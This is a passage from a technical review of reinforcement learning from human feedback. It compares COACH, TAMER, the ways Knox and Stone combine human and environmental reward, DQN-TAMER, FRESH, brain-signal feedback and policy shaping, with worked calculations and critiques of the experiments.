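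MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the other two, which the trainer built up in stages, such as driving to the cylinder after first learning to follow the ball as a lure. Teaching in stages required the trainer to reinforce a long sequence of past actions, which COACH allows through an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of what the agent has recently done. The weight of past actions halved about every half second with ordinary feedback, but took nearly four minutes to halve with a special reward of +4.

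The trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for. Zhang and colleagues caution that COACH's results could depend on the trainer's expertise.

In the same paper, MacGlashan and colleagues made a more even comparison by running three algorithms on a simulated grid with three kinds of computed feedback, 99 times for each combination.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
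|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only at the goal, penalty in forbidden cells | Learned well | Could fail | Poor, but reasonable with an eligibility trace |
| The same, plus a reward for every optimal move | Failed because of positive circuits | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Advantage over the current policy | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failed after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

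Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was built for. COACH handled the other kinds best, although it needed an eligibility trace for sparse rewards. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) suggests that an algorithm could instead infer what type of feedback its trainer gives and adapt as it learns. The two large groups in Experiment 1a are a good reason to try this.

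*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH, which replaced COACH's simple policy with a neural network that worked from the images on the screen. In Minecraft, Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, each within 10 to 15 minutes and from fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but on patrol it often stopped and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. The only trainers were two of the paper's authors, so these results don't show how the method would work with ordinary users.

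### Which errors remain under a better reading?

The objection is right about positive circuits, since neither the inferring learner nor COACH needs to add up feedback across steps. It is also partly right about standards that rise during training. Less praise for the same move is an error if the algorithm expects fixed scores, but COACH treats it as a sign that the move is no longer an improvement. This works only if the trainer compares the agent with itself. People in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments changed their ratings after watching a different agent, which would mislead COACH too.

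The agent also misreads guidance, and better algorithms could correct this. All three learners would take a reward for an empty bowl as approval of whatever the robot had just done. An inferring learner could allow for the reward being a hint about the next action, although Ho and colleagues' version does not.

Praise for mediocre behaviour is a harder case, and its effect depends on the algorithm. Suppose that in some state a generous trainer gives +0.5 for a mediocre action and +1 for the best one. Ho and colleagues' inferring learner tries the mediocre action first and then, like the dogs in Experiment 3a, takes the best action only one time in five. Over five visits, the mediocre action earns 4 × 0.5 = 2 points and the best action earns 1. If all policies were equally probable at the start, the learner becomes increasingly certain that the mediocre action is correct.

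COACH can avoid this problem. With the same probabilities, the average feedback is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The best action is rated above this average and the mediocre one below it, so the policy on average shifts towards the best action. If the trainer adds the same amount to every rating in a state, the addition cancels out. This works only if the trainer rates the actions consistently and the agent chooses them at random according to its policy. Deep COACH instead always takes the most probable action, because random behaviour is hard for a trainer to judge.

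A trainer's false beliefs about the task remain a problem under every reading of her feedback, because an algorithm that interprets the feedback more accurately also reproduces her mistakes more faithfully. The corridor trainer who mistakenly thinks the way out of cell B is to the left gives feedback that reflects that belief. The inferring learner identifies the policy she has in mind. After ten rounds of praise worth 0.5 each, the odds that "left" is her target have risen by a factor of about 22,000. COACH also learns to go left, because she judges each action's advantage from her mistaken picture of the corridor.

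Teachers can be just as wrong about the learner. In Experiment 2a, none of the 37 participants chose "not responsive at all" to describe a dog that ignored everything they did.

An agent could avoid some of these mistakes by inferring the trainer's goal instead of her preferred actions, much as the toddler could infer that his mother was worried about the knife. If the robot concluded that the trainer wanted it to go through the door, and could see where the door was, it could turn right despite her feedback. But it would need information about the task from somewhere other than the trainer, and knowing her goal would not help if she was wrong about which outcome was worth reaching.

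## Why can an agent not ignore the environmental reward, and how can it use both signals?

When a task has a programmed reward, the agent has evidence that doesn't depend on what the trainer believes. Environmental reward can be slow and uninformative, but with enough of it the agent can find out where the trainer was wrong.

### When the environment becomes the better guide

Suppose, as a made-up example, that action A is really worth 0.5 and action B 0.6. The trainer overrates A by 0.2, so on average she rates A at 0.7 and B at 0.6. An agent that trusts her will keep preferring A, however many ratings it collects. Her ratings also contain random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The environmental reward is right on average, but luck makes it vary much more, with a standard deviation of 1.

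The mean squared error of an average is its bias squared plus its variance. After n samples of action A, the errors are

human: 0.2² + 0.1²/n = 0.04 + 0.01/n

environment: 1²/n = 1/n

After one sample, the trainer's error is 0.05 and the environment's is 1, so the trainer gives a much better estimate. But most of her error is bias, which more ratings don't reduce. Nine more ratings only lower her error to 0.041, and it never falls below 0.04. The two errors are equal at n = 0.99/0.04 = 24.75, so the environment gives the better estimate from the 25th sample onwards.

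The agent can also combine the two estimates, with weight w on the trainer's and 1 − w on the environment's. If their random errors are independent, the squared error of the combination is

w²(0.04 + 0.01/n) + (1 − w)²/n

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (1/n) / (0.04 + 0.01/n + 1/n) = 1 / (1.01 + 0.04n)

| Samples n | Human error | Environmental error | Best weight on the human | Combined error |
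|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 1.000 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.71 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

If the agent uses the same weight w for both actions, A scores 0.5 + 0.2w on average and B scores 0.6. B scores higher only if w is below 0.5, so an agent with w fixed at 0.6 settles on A however long it trains.

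Early on, the trainer's advantage is in ruling out bad actions. Suppose there is also an action C that is worth nothing, and she rates it accurately. One rating each of B and C puts them in the right order almost every time, whereas one environmental reward each does so only two times in three. Using rewards alone, the agent would have to try each about 30 times to be 99 per cent sure of the order, and it would need about 540 tries each of A and B to tell them apart with 95 per cent certainty. The trainer can therefore spare the agent a lot of pointless exploration, and the environmental reward can correct her mistakes about actions that are close in value.

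According to *CueLearner* (2025), access to environmental reward also reduces the amount of human data an agent needs.

A designer can't use the formula for w directly because it contains the trainer's bias, and a designer who knew the bias would subtract it instead. In real systems, the weight on the human's feedback should still start high and fall. Some of the methods below lower it on a fixed schedule, others keep it constant, and some later systems adjust it to how reliable the feedback seems.

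### When the programmed reward is missing or wrong

The argument depends on the environmental reward being right on average. But in many tasks nobody has written a reward function, so the agent has nothing to check the trainer's judgement against. Knox and colleagues designed TAMER for this case, and Knox and Stone see it as a strength that people who can't program can decide entirely what the agent should do.

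A programmed reward can also be wrong. Suppose that A and B are two routes across a workshop, and that B is quicker but passes close to people. A reward function that measures only speed scores B at 0.6 and A at 0.5. The trainer's extra 0.2 for A is then the agent's only information about safety, not a bias, and the agent loses it if the weight on the trainer's feedback fades to zero. The numbers are the same as before, so the agent cannot tell from them whether the trainer is biased or the reward is incomplete.

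*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from this second case. It points out that people may prefer safety to performance, and it has the agent maximise

r = r_env + λ r_human

where r_env is the environmental reward, r_human is the predicted human reward, and λ sets the strength of the human preference. Here what people want is part of the task objective. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, take the opposite position. For them only the environmental reward defines good behaviour, and the human model provides "guidance but not an objective". Much of the disagreement about how to weight the two signals comes down to this choice, which a designer has to make before picking an algorithm.

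### Eight ways to combine the signals

The obvious way to use both signals is to add them, as Thomaz and colleagues' kitchen robot did when it maximised the trainer's reward plus the game's penalty for disasters. Knox and colleagues objected that the sum loses information. A trainer's rating already takes the future into account, so an agent can use it directly as advice about what to do. An agent that receives only the sum can't separate this advice from a reward that covers a single step. The designer also has to decide how many points a key press is worth and tune that scale for each task and probably for each trainer, unless the trainer understands the reward function well enough to set the scale herself.

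In 2010, Knox and Stone compared this method with seven others, hoping to keep TAMER's fast start without its plateau. In each case, a person had already trained a TAMER agent, which produced a fixed model Ĥ(s, a) of that person's rewards. Sarsa then learned action values Q(s, a) from the environmental reward, with help from Ĥ. The table uses Knox and Stone's 2012 names for four of the methods and descriptive names for the rest.

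| Method | What it changes | How the human influence recedes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds wĤ(s, a) to the environmental reward | w shrinks by 2 per cent per episode |
| Extra feature | Gives Ĥ(s, a) to the action-value model as one more input | Learning can reduce the weight on that input |
| Pre-trained values | Fits Q to a multiple of Ĥ before Sarsa starts, using 100,000 random examples | Learning overwrites the starting values |
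| Q augmentation | Adds a multiple of Ĥ to Q, both for choosing actions and for updating Q | It stays constant |
| Extra action | Adds the option "do what the TAMER agent would do", with a preset value | Learning corrects the preset value |
| Action biasing | Adds wĤ(s, a) to Q, but only for choosing actions | w shrinks by 2 per cent per episode |
| Control sharing | Lets the TAMER agent choose the action with probability p | p starts at 1 and shrinks by 2 per cent per episode |
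| Potential-based bonus | Rewards moves to states where the best available Ĥ is higher | It stays constant |

A shrinkage of 2 per cent per episode halves the influence every 34 episodes and leaves 13 per cent of it after 100.

The methods differ most in how they affect learning. With action biasing, the human model influences which actions the agent tries, but the agent still learns their values from the environmental reward alone. Reward shaping changes the values themselves and can bring back positive circuits. In Mountain Car, the environmental reward is −1 per step. If the predicted human reward averages 0.2 around some loop in the valley and w is 10, each step of the loop yields an average of 2 − 1 = +1. As w fades, it falls below 5 after 35 episodes and the loop's net reward becomes negative, but by then the agent has learned values that it must unlearn.

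### A typical trainer and the best of 19

Knox and Stone tested the methods in Mountain Car with models from two of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents there. One model performed near the middle of the group and the other was the best. Each run lasted 500 episodes, and they averaged results over at least 30 runs. They compared every method with Sarsa alone and with the fixed TAMER agent, using total reward over the whole run and average reward over the last 100 episodes.

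Action biasing collected the most reward over the whole run with both models, followed by control sharing. At the end of the run, action biasing performed about as well as the best of the other methods. Reward shaping and Q augmentation also beat Sarsa in both total reward and end-of-run performance. With the typical trainer's model, several combinations beat both Sarsa and the TAMER agent on both measures. With the best trainer's model, several combinations still beat the TAMER agent at the end of the run, but only action biasing and control sharing collected more reward over the whole run.

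The better final results are more surprising than the faster learning, because an agent with a correct reward signal should in principle catch up eventually. Knox and Stone tested this by running Sarsa alone for 1,000 episodes. It ended at about 99 or 103 steps per episode, depending on its starting values, and almost all the combinations that had been ahead of it after 500 episodes were still ahead. Sarsa can settle into a mediocre policy because it learns mostly about the actions it tries, and the human model evidently led it to try better ones.

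The methods that altered the value model at the start did badly. With both trainers, the extra feature did worse than Sarsa alone. The extra action helped with the best trainer's model but did much worse than Sarsa with the typical one, so it is a poor choice for anyone who can't pick the trainer. Pre-trained values gave only a small and unreliable gain. Knox and Stone suggest that Sarsa's settings, tuned for the original value model, no longer suited the altered one. They didn't retune them for each method, so these results may understate what the altered models could do.

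The extra feature, Ĥ, had another drawback because it has a value for every state and action. Each adjustment to its weight changes the agent's estimates everywhere, so learning from one part of the valley disturbs what the agent knows about the rest.

Knox and Stone also concluded that the human influence should be gentle and fade smoothly. Three of the four successful methods used a fading weight, and none of the four weakest did. Action biasing also collected significantly more reward than control sharing, which hands over either the whole decision or none of it. But eight methods on one task are a small sample for finding patterns, especially since the methods differ in several ways at once. For each method with a parameter, the researchers also tried four to six values and reported the best result, so a user who has to guess the value should expect worse results.

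### The effect of starting values

The ranking also depended on the agent's initial action values. Knox and Stone ran every method twice, once with all values starting at 0 and once with them starting at about −120. A good policy can reach the goal from anywhere in about 120 steps, so 0 is far too optimistic and −120 is slightly pessimistic. Sarsa on its own did better over 500 episodes with the optimistic start, but nearly all the combinations did better with the pessimistic one. With the optimistic start, only reward shaping consistently finished ahead of Sarsa.

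Optimistic initial values work against a trainer's advice. Suppose that in some state the correct action is worth −100, the wrong one is worth −110, and the trainer favours the correct one. Both estimates start at 0. The agent takes her advice, and its estimate for the correct action falls to, say, −30. The estimate for the wrong action is still 0 because the agent hasn't tried it, so the estimates now favour the wrong action, and the agent can only find out that it is worse by trying it. If both estimates start at −120 instead, the same experience raises the estimate for the correct action, and the estimates then agree with the trainer.

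The starting values that suit an agent when it learns by itself may be wrong once a person helps it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add human feedback to an existing system.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A fading weight protects the agent's final policy by removing the human influence. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 that some bonuses can stay for good without changing which policy is best. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, sets out their method. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that look more promising. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

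F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

on top of the environmental reward. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. Only −φ(s₀) remains if the potentials are bounded, γ is below 1, and the potential is 0 where the task ends. Every policy that starts from s₀ receives this same total bonus, so the bonuses can't change how the policies rank.

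In the earlier task, an agent goes from A through B to a goal, with γ = 0.9, φ(A) = 1, φ(B) = 2 and φ(goal) = 0. Moving from A to B gives a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, moving back gives −1.1, and moving from B to the goal gives −2. Going straight to the goal therefore gives a total discounted bonus of 0.8 − 0.9 × 2 = −1. One lap from A to B and back gives 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19, so endless laps give −0.19/(1 − 0.81) = −1 as well. Because the two totals are equal, the agent gains nothing from circling, and whether it should finish depends only on the environmental reward.

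A trainer is unlikely to produce these numbers, because she would have to punish the agent for reaching the goal. Knox and Stone instead computed potentials from the human model, setting φ(s) to the highest Ĥ(s, a) over all actions in state s.

The resulting bonus had less influence than any of the other seven methods. Knox and Stone think that human reward contains a good deal of information about which action is best in a state, but little about which states are better than others. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for the correct action in every state and −1 for the rest. The highest Ĥ is then 1 in every state, so all the potentials are equal and the bonus gives the agent no information, even though the trainer's feedback described a perfect policy. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't compare states. If they had trained a different kind of agent, their rewards might have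 contained more useful information about states.

The formula in the 2010 paper was also a problem. It is a constant times φ(s′) − φ(s), without the factor γ, so the bonuses no longer cancel exactly if the agent discounts future rewards. In the example with A and B, the endless laps would collect a bonus of about +0.53, compared with −0.8 for going straight to the goal, so the positive circuit returns. Mountain Car also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, as Knox and Stone mention in a footnote, because some policies never reach the goal. The weak result therefore doesn't prove that a properly built potential would fail.

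Even a correct potential can do less than one might expect. Wiewiora proved that a Q-learning agent with the bonus makes exactly the same updates as an agent without it whose starting values are higher by φ(s). With the bonus, the error that drives each update is

r + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Grouping each potential with the Q next to it turns this into

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + φ(s)]

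which is the ordinary error for an agent whose values all contain φ from the start. The two agents also choose the same actions under the usual selection rules, because φ(s) raises all the actions in a state equally. The bonus thus amounts to a first guess about how good each state is. Wiewiora warns that a bad guess can slow learning badly, since an agent with starting values that are too low may need a very long time to find the goal at all.

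The potential can also depend on both the state and the action, which preserves the trainer's opinion about actions. The bonus becomes γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a), and the agent adds φ to its action values when choosing an action. Knox and Stone point out that Q augmentation is equivalent to this method in tasks with finitely many states and actions, under common rules for selecting actions. That may be why Q augmentation beat Sarsa in Mountain Car, while the bonus based on states alone barely helped.

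### A second task

In 2012 Knox and Stone tested the four successful methods again, in Mountain Car and in cart pole, where the agent gets +1 for every step that it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. One of the two researchers trained the human model for cart pole. They counted a method as fully successful if it beat both Sarsa and the TAMER agent, over the whole run and at its end.

Action biasing and control sharing succeeded fully in both tasks. Q augmentation also succeeded fully in cart pole, but it collected significantly less reward than either of those methods. Reward shaping did not significantly change Sarsa's performance in cart pole, even with the best weight the researchers tried.

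They also reported results for a range of weights, which the earlier study had left out. Action biasing and control sharing again did better than the other methods: they hurt performance less at their worst setting, helped over a wider range, and had settings that worked in both tasks. Sarsa's starting values were pessimistic throughout, so the study doesn't show whether the advantage holds with optimistic ones.

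Knox and Stone concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it interferes with the updates to Q. This explains the results more convincingly than the fading weight does, because reward shaping also used one and still failed in cart pole. Most researchers who proposed combining the signals had instead suggested reward shaping, probably because human reward looks like something to add to the environmental reward. Reward shaping is usually meant to guide exploration, and action biasing does that without giving the agent false information about the value of what it finds.

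### Learning from both signals at once

In all these experiments, the person finished giving feedback before Sarsa began. This order suits a robot that can train in simulation before it practises on expensive hardware, but not a trainer who sees an agent going wrong halfway through and wants to step in.

A weight that fades with the number of episodes is no use to this trainer, since it may already be close to zero when she arrives. Knox and Stone therefore tied the weight to recent training. Each feature of the state and action has a trace e between 0 and 1, which rises when the trainer is teaching while that feature is active and decays at other times. The weight on the human model is

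β = c × (e · f) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where f lists how active each feature is at the moment and c sets the maximum. Suppose there are two features, and the trainer has recently taught the agent only where the first is active, so that e = (1, 0). In a state with f = (0.8, 0.2) the weight is 0.8c, and in a state with f = (0.2, 0.8) it is 0.2c. The agent follows her where she has just been teaching and relies on its own experience elsewhere. If she leaves for good, the traces decay and the environmental reward takes over everywhere.

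A trainer wants the agent to respond quickly but also to keep what it has already learned. If it obeyed her completely from the first key press, it would abandon its existing policy, and she would have to teach it everything from scratch. With the traces, her influence builds up over several steps, so she has time to approve of the good parts of the existing behaviour and criticise the rest.

Knox and Stone tried action biasing and control sharing in this form, with training starting either in the first episode or after 20 to 25 episodes of Sarsa alone. Both methods did better than Sarsa in both tasks. The result was least clear for control sharing with late training in cart pole, but those agents still earned almost twice Sarsa's reward.

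Agents that a person trained from the beginning had the highest average reward over a run. To test whether earlier practice helped, the researchers also compared the agents from the moment their training started. Those that had practised first did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, although they received fewer episodes of training. Their earlier learning from the environment was apparently still useful once the person began training them.

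This result does not establish the benefit of training after some practice, although Knox and Stone say it does so "conclusively". Each condition had three runs, and one of the researchers was the only trainer. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical significance in the main comparison with Sarsa. A trainer who knows the algorithm also knows when to intervene, so people without that knowledge might benefit less from the method. Other researchers have let the agent alternate between practice and periods in which a person labels its past actions, which reduces the time pressure.

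### Deep networks and a trainer who leaves

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, brought action biasing to deep neural networks. Their agent has one network for Q, trained on the environmental reward, and another for Ĥ, trained on feedback. It takes the action with the highest value of

α_Q Q(s, a) + α_H Ĥ(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, and α_H shrinks by 0.01 per cent at every step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps. With α_H = 0 the agent is an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, and with α_Q = 0 it is Deep TAMER.

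The tests used an 8 × 8 maze and a small taxi game in which the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. A program replaced the trainer. It gave +1 for a move that reduced the distance to the current target and −1 otherwise, but its feedback was sometimes one or two steps late and often missing. In some tests, it stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes.

Reward shaping helped the DQN when feedback was immediate. Its advantage over a plain DQN disappeared when feedback was delayed, since a delay can attach a rating to the wrong move. Deep TAMER stopped improving when the feedback ended. DQN-TAMER did best in both games and kept improving after the feedback ended, because it could still learn from the environmental reward.

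Real trainers cause the most trouble when they reward an agent for going in circles. The simulated trainer didn't do this, because its +1 for a step forward and −1 for the step back cancel out, at least without discounting. But it measured distance as if there were no walls, so it punished correct moves wherever a wall forced a detour. Arakawa and colleagues don't discuss this bias. Gradually reducing the weight on the trainer's feedback is the right remedy for such an error. The researchers also had a small robot car learn a maze from a person's facial expressions, which the software misread about 15 per cent of the time, but they present this only as a demonstration.

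*FRESH* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) returned to reward shaping and kept the weights constant. A person watched recordings of the agent playing Atari games and marked actions and states as good or bad, or said that she couldn't tell. A neural network with ten separate outputs for actions and ten for states learned to predict her judgements. If the outputs agreed closely enough, the agent received a bonus of 0.2 for taking the predicted best action and 0.1 for reaching a state predicted to be good.

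In Bowling, FRESH averaged 187 points, 21 per cent more than an expert human player, while an improved version of DQN that learned from the game's score alone averaged 70.5. But Deep TAMER had reached about 180 without using the game's score, so the Bowling results are limited evidence for the value of combining the signals. Skiing provides better evidence, because FRESH matched the expert there and outperformed the policy that always took the action FRESH's feedback network predicted to be best. The environmental reward had therefore contributed something that the feedback lacked.

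Early in training, the agent sometimes got stuck repeating the same few states. This was the positive circuits problem again. It arose because the conversion into rewards turned every judgement into a bonus of zero or more, so the agent could gain by lingering wherever it found approval and was never worse off for it. Generous trainers can't have caused the problem, because they gave about five "bad" labels for every "good" one. Xiao and colleagues had to add a penalty for standing nearly still, which cancelled the bonus.

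Agreement among the outputs is a check for unfamiliar situations, not for trainer error, because all the outputs learned from the same person's labels. If she consistently marks a bad action as good, they will agree with one another and with her. The filter also removed few predictions at its best setting, keeping about 97 per cent of those about actions and 85 per cent of those about states.

### How strong should the human signal be?

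Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied the weight systematically with a form of feedback that requires no key presses. When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up. The researchers trained a network to estimate from such recordings the probability p that a person had perceived an error. The agent then received

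r = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

so an apparent error cost it up to 0.5α and an apparently correct action earned up to 0.5α. The task was to have a simulated robot arm with seven joints carry an object past obstacles to a target area. The environmental reward covered only success and collisions.

| Weight α | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (environmental reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
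| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A weight of 0.3 worked best. At 0.5 the arm collided least but also succeeded least, and Kim and colleagues describe its behaviour as overly cautious. They attribute this to noise in the brain signals, which a high weight amplifies. But noise alone would be more likely to make the arm erratic than cautious. The caution suggests a systematic bias, such as the network tending to read bold movements as mistakes, but the study didn't test for this.

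The differences in the table are small compared with the spread of the results, which was 32 to 45 percentage points for the success rates. By the paper's own figures, there were more collisions at weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 than without feedback, although the paper says small and moderate weights reduced collisions. With the weight fixed at 0.3, signals from nearly all of the 12 people sped up learning. But those people never saw the simulated arm. Their recordings came from an earlier experiment with a robot, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched the recordings to the arm's movements.

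An earlier study from the same group, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got the best results at 0.7. The weights in the two papers may not be comparable, because a weight's effect depends on the size of the rewards it multiplies. The best value also depends on how hard the task is and how well the software reads the signals, so a designer can't simply copy the number from either paper.

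The earlier study suggests starting with a low weight on the human reward, so that the agent explores, and raising it later to emphasise human preferences. Knox and Stone's methods instead start with a high weight and lower it. Under the sum r_env + αr_human, actions A and B from the start of this section score 0.5 + 0.7α and 0.6 + 0.6α, so if the weight α rises above 1 and stays there, the agent permanently prefers A. That is a mistake if the trainer merely overrates A, but correct if she knows of a danger in B that the programmed reward omits.

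## How should an agent learn from critiques of its actions?

An agent can treat a critique as evidence about which action is right while it continues to learn from the environment. Knox and Stone's methods instead turn feedback into a number and tune its weight. An agent that treats critiques as evidence still needs some way to decide how much to trust them.

### Alternating practice and critique

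Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, built a system of this kind for Wargus, a strategy game in which the agent's five military units fight five enemy units. Each unit repeatedly picks a target from the ten units on the map, including those on its own side. Battles move too fast for live feedback, and few people could demonstrate good play by hand, so the system alternates between critique and practice sessions. In a critique session, the user scrolls back and forth through a battle and can mark any available action as good or bad, even one the agent didn't take. In a practice session, the agent fights more battles and updates its policy from both the critiques and the rewards.

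The policy has adjustable weights θ, and the agent looks for the weights that maximise

J = λU − (1 − λ)L

U is the return the agent estimates from recorded practice battles. A battle counts double if the new policy is twice as likely to produce it as the policy that played it. The loss L measures how much the new policy disagrees with the critiques. λ sets how much the agent learns from practice rather than critiques, from 0 (critiques only) to 1 (practice only).

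To define L, Judah and colleagues assume that the user has a set of equally good actions in mind for each state, and that the agent only needs to pick one of them. Users seldom mark the whole set, so the formula averages over all the sets that fit the marks, with each unmarked action as likely to be good as bad. If users never mislabel anything, the result is, apart from a constant,

L = −Σ ln(1 + p⁺ − p⁻)

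The sum runs over the states with labels, and p⁺ and p⁻ are the policy's probabilities of taking actions marked good and bad in each state. A policy that always takes an action marked good has a loss of −ln 2, or about −0.69, in that state. A policy that always takes an unmarked action has a loss of 0, so the user can leave good actions unmarked without implying that they are bad. If she marks two actions as good, the agent may choose either.

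Assuming error-free labels is risky. A policy that always takes an action marked "bad" has an infinite loss, so for any λ below 1, one mistaken "bad" label on the only correct action rules out a policy that always takes it. The general formula includes error rates that can prevent this, but Judah and colleagues set them to zero in their experiments. With a 10 per cent error rate for "bad" labels, the same policy's loss would be only about 1.6 higher than that of a policy that always takes an unmarked action.

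They made up for this in the way they chose λ. An earlier system had changed the weight on a schedule, but they found the best value varied widely with the user, the task and the quality of the labels. Their agent therefore finds the best policy for each of 11 values of λ from 0 to 1, tries all 11 in the game, and keeps the one that earns the most environmental reward. The agent can thus discover that a user's critiques are harmful and discard them, but it can't discard one bad label and keep the rest, because a single λ applies to them all.

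### Ten users and a frustrating wait

Ten people who had never used the system each taught two agents, one on each of two maps. They had 30 minutes to teach the agent that learned only from labels and 60 minutes to teach the one that also practised, because each practice session took three to seven minutes. A positive score means the agent's side won, and the size of the score is the number of hit points the survivors had left.

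Both agents did much better than one that practised without critiques, which reached −7 on one map and 12 on the other after 500 battles. But practice didn't help the users. Nine of the ten reached a score of 50 with labels alone, compared with six when the agent also practised. Six reached 80 with labels alone, compared with four when the agent also practised.

Judah and colleagues suggest several reasons. Users had to wait for each practice session to end, and most gave the practising agent only about half as many labels. Practice sometimes produced a poor policy that seemed to ignore the users' critiques, which frustrated them and may have made their later critiques worse. The method for choosing λ may also have contributed. The agent chose the best of 11 policies after a limited number of trial battles, so a policy that gave the critiques little weight could be chosen by luck.

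To remove the effects of waiting and frustration, the researchers took the labels of four users, the best and the worst on each map, and let the agent practise for 100 battles using those labels.

| User | Labels given | Score without practice | Score after 100 practice battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (second map) | 36 | 21 | 88 |
| 2 (second map) | 91 | 64 | 119 |
| 3 (first map) | 115 | −96 | 93 |
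| 4 (first map) | 33 | 160 | 161 |

With fixed labels, practice helped everyone except user 4, whose labels were already sufficient. The scores are for the best policy found so far, a measure that favours longer practice, but Judah and colleagues report the same conclusions for the latest policy. Without practice, user 3 got the worst result despite giving the most labels, and using three quarters of them instead of half lowered the score from −86 to −130, perhaps because the additional labels included mistakes. After 20 practice battles, the larger set was ahead again. This is a small but direct example of environmental reward making up for poor critiques.

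### Policy shaping

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) replaced the search over weights with a single quantity, the *consistency* C, the probability that a label is correct. Its algorithm, Advise, uses C to calculate how much a set of labels should count.

Suppose the trainer has labelled an action "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If the action really is right, the probability of these labels is proportional to Cᵘ(1 − C)ᵛ. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to Cᵛ(1 − C)ᵘ. When both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule divides the first expression by the sum of the two. The common factors cancel, leaving only the difference Δ = u − v:

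P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If each label is correct with probability C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is right, two give 0.94 and three give 0.985. Ten "right" labels and seven "wrong" ones also give 0.985. With C = 0.5 the labels are random, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many there are.

The formula also applies to a choice between two actions when exactly one is right and the trainer has labelled only one of them. For more actions, Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer has a single correct action in mind for each state. The probability that action a is correct is then proportional to C^Δₐ × (1 − C)^S, where S is the sum of the net counts for all the other actions, so approval of one action counts as evidence against the others.

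The agent also learns from the environment, using a version of Q-learning that keeps a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. It draws values from these distributions many times and counts how often each action comes out on top, which gives the probability that the action is best according to the environment. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities:

π(s, a) ∝ π_env(s, a) × π_labels(s, a)

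If the environment favours an action by 3 to 1 and the labels favour it by 4 to 1, the combined odds are 12 to 1. In an unfamiliar state, the environmental probabilities are nearly equal, so the labels determine the choice. As the agent gains experience, those probabilities move apart and affect the choice more, without a schedule for fading out the labels.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Policy Shaping* objected that a net count of labels is still a value. Griffith and colleagues replied that the count never enters the agent's estimates of future reward. This prevents positive circuits, but the objection has some merit. If the environmental policy is a softmax of the action values at temperature 1 and C = 0.8, multiplying by the label probabilities is the same as adding 1.39 to an action's value for each net "right" label. The addition applies only when the agent chooses an action, so the method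 is equivalent to action biasing with a weight derived from C. The advantage of Advise is that C has a meaning outside the algorithm, so a designer can measure it instead of tuning it.

### Tests with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, on a 5 × 5 grid, the agent had to eat two food pellets and avoid a ghost. In Frogger, on a 4 × 4 grid, it had to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. A program supplied the labels from a hand-prepared list of correct actions. Where a state had several optimal actions, the researchers subtracted 10 points for all but one, so the games would fit Advise's assumption that each state has only one.

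On a scale where 0 is the result without a teacher and 1 is the most reward possible, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when every action received a correct label. Action biasing, the best alternative, scored 0.58 and 0.16. When only half the actions received labels and 80 per cent of the labels were correct, Advise scored higher than action biasing in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). Across all eight tests, Advise stayed near or above the result without a teacher, while action biasing, reward shaping and control sharing each fell clearly below that result at least once.

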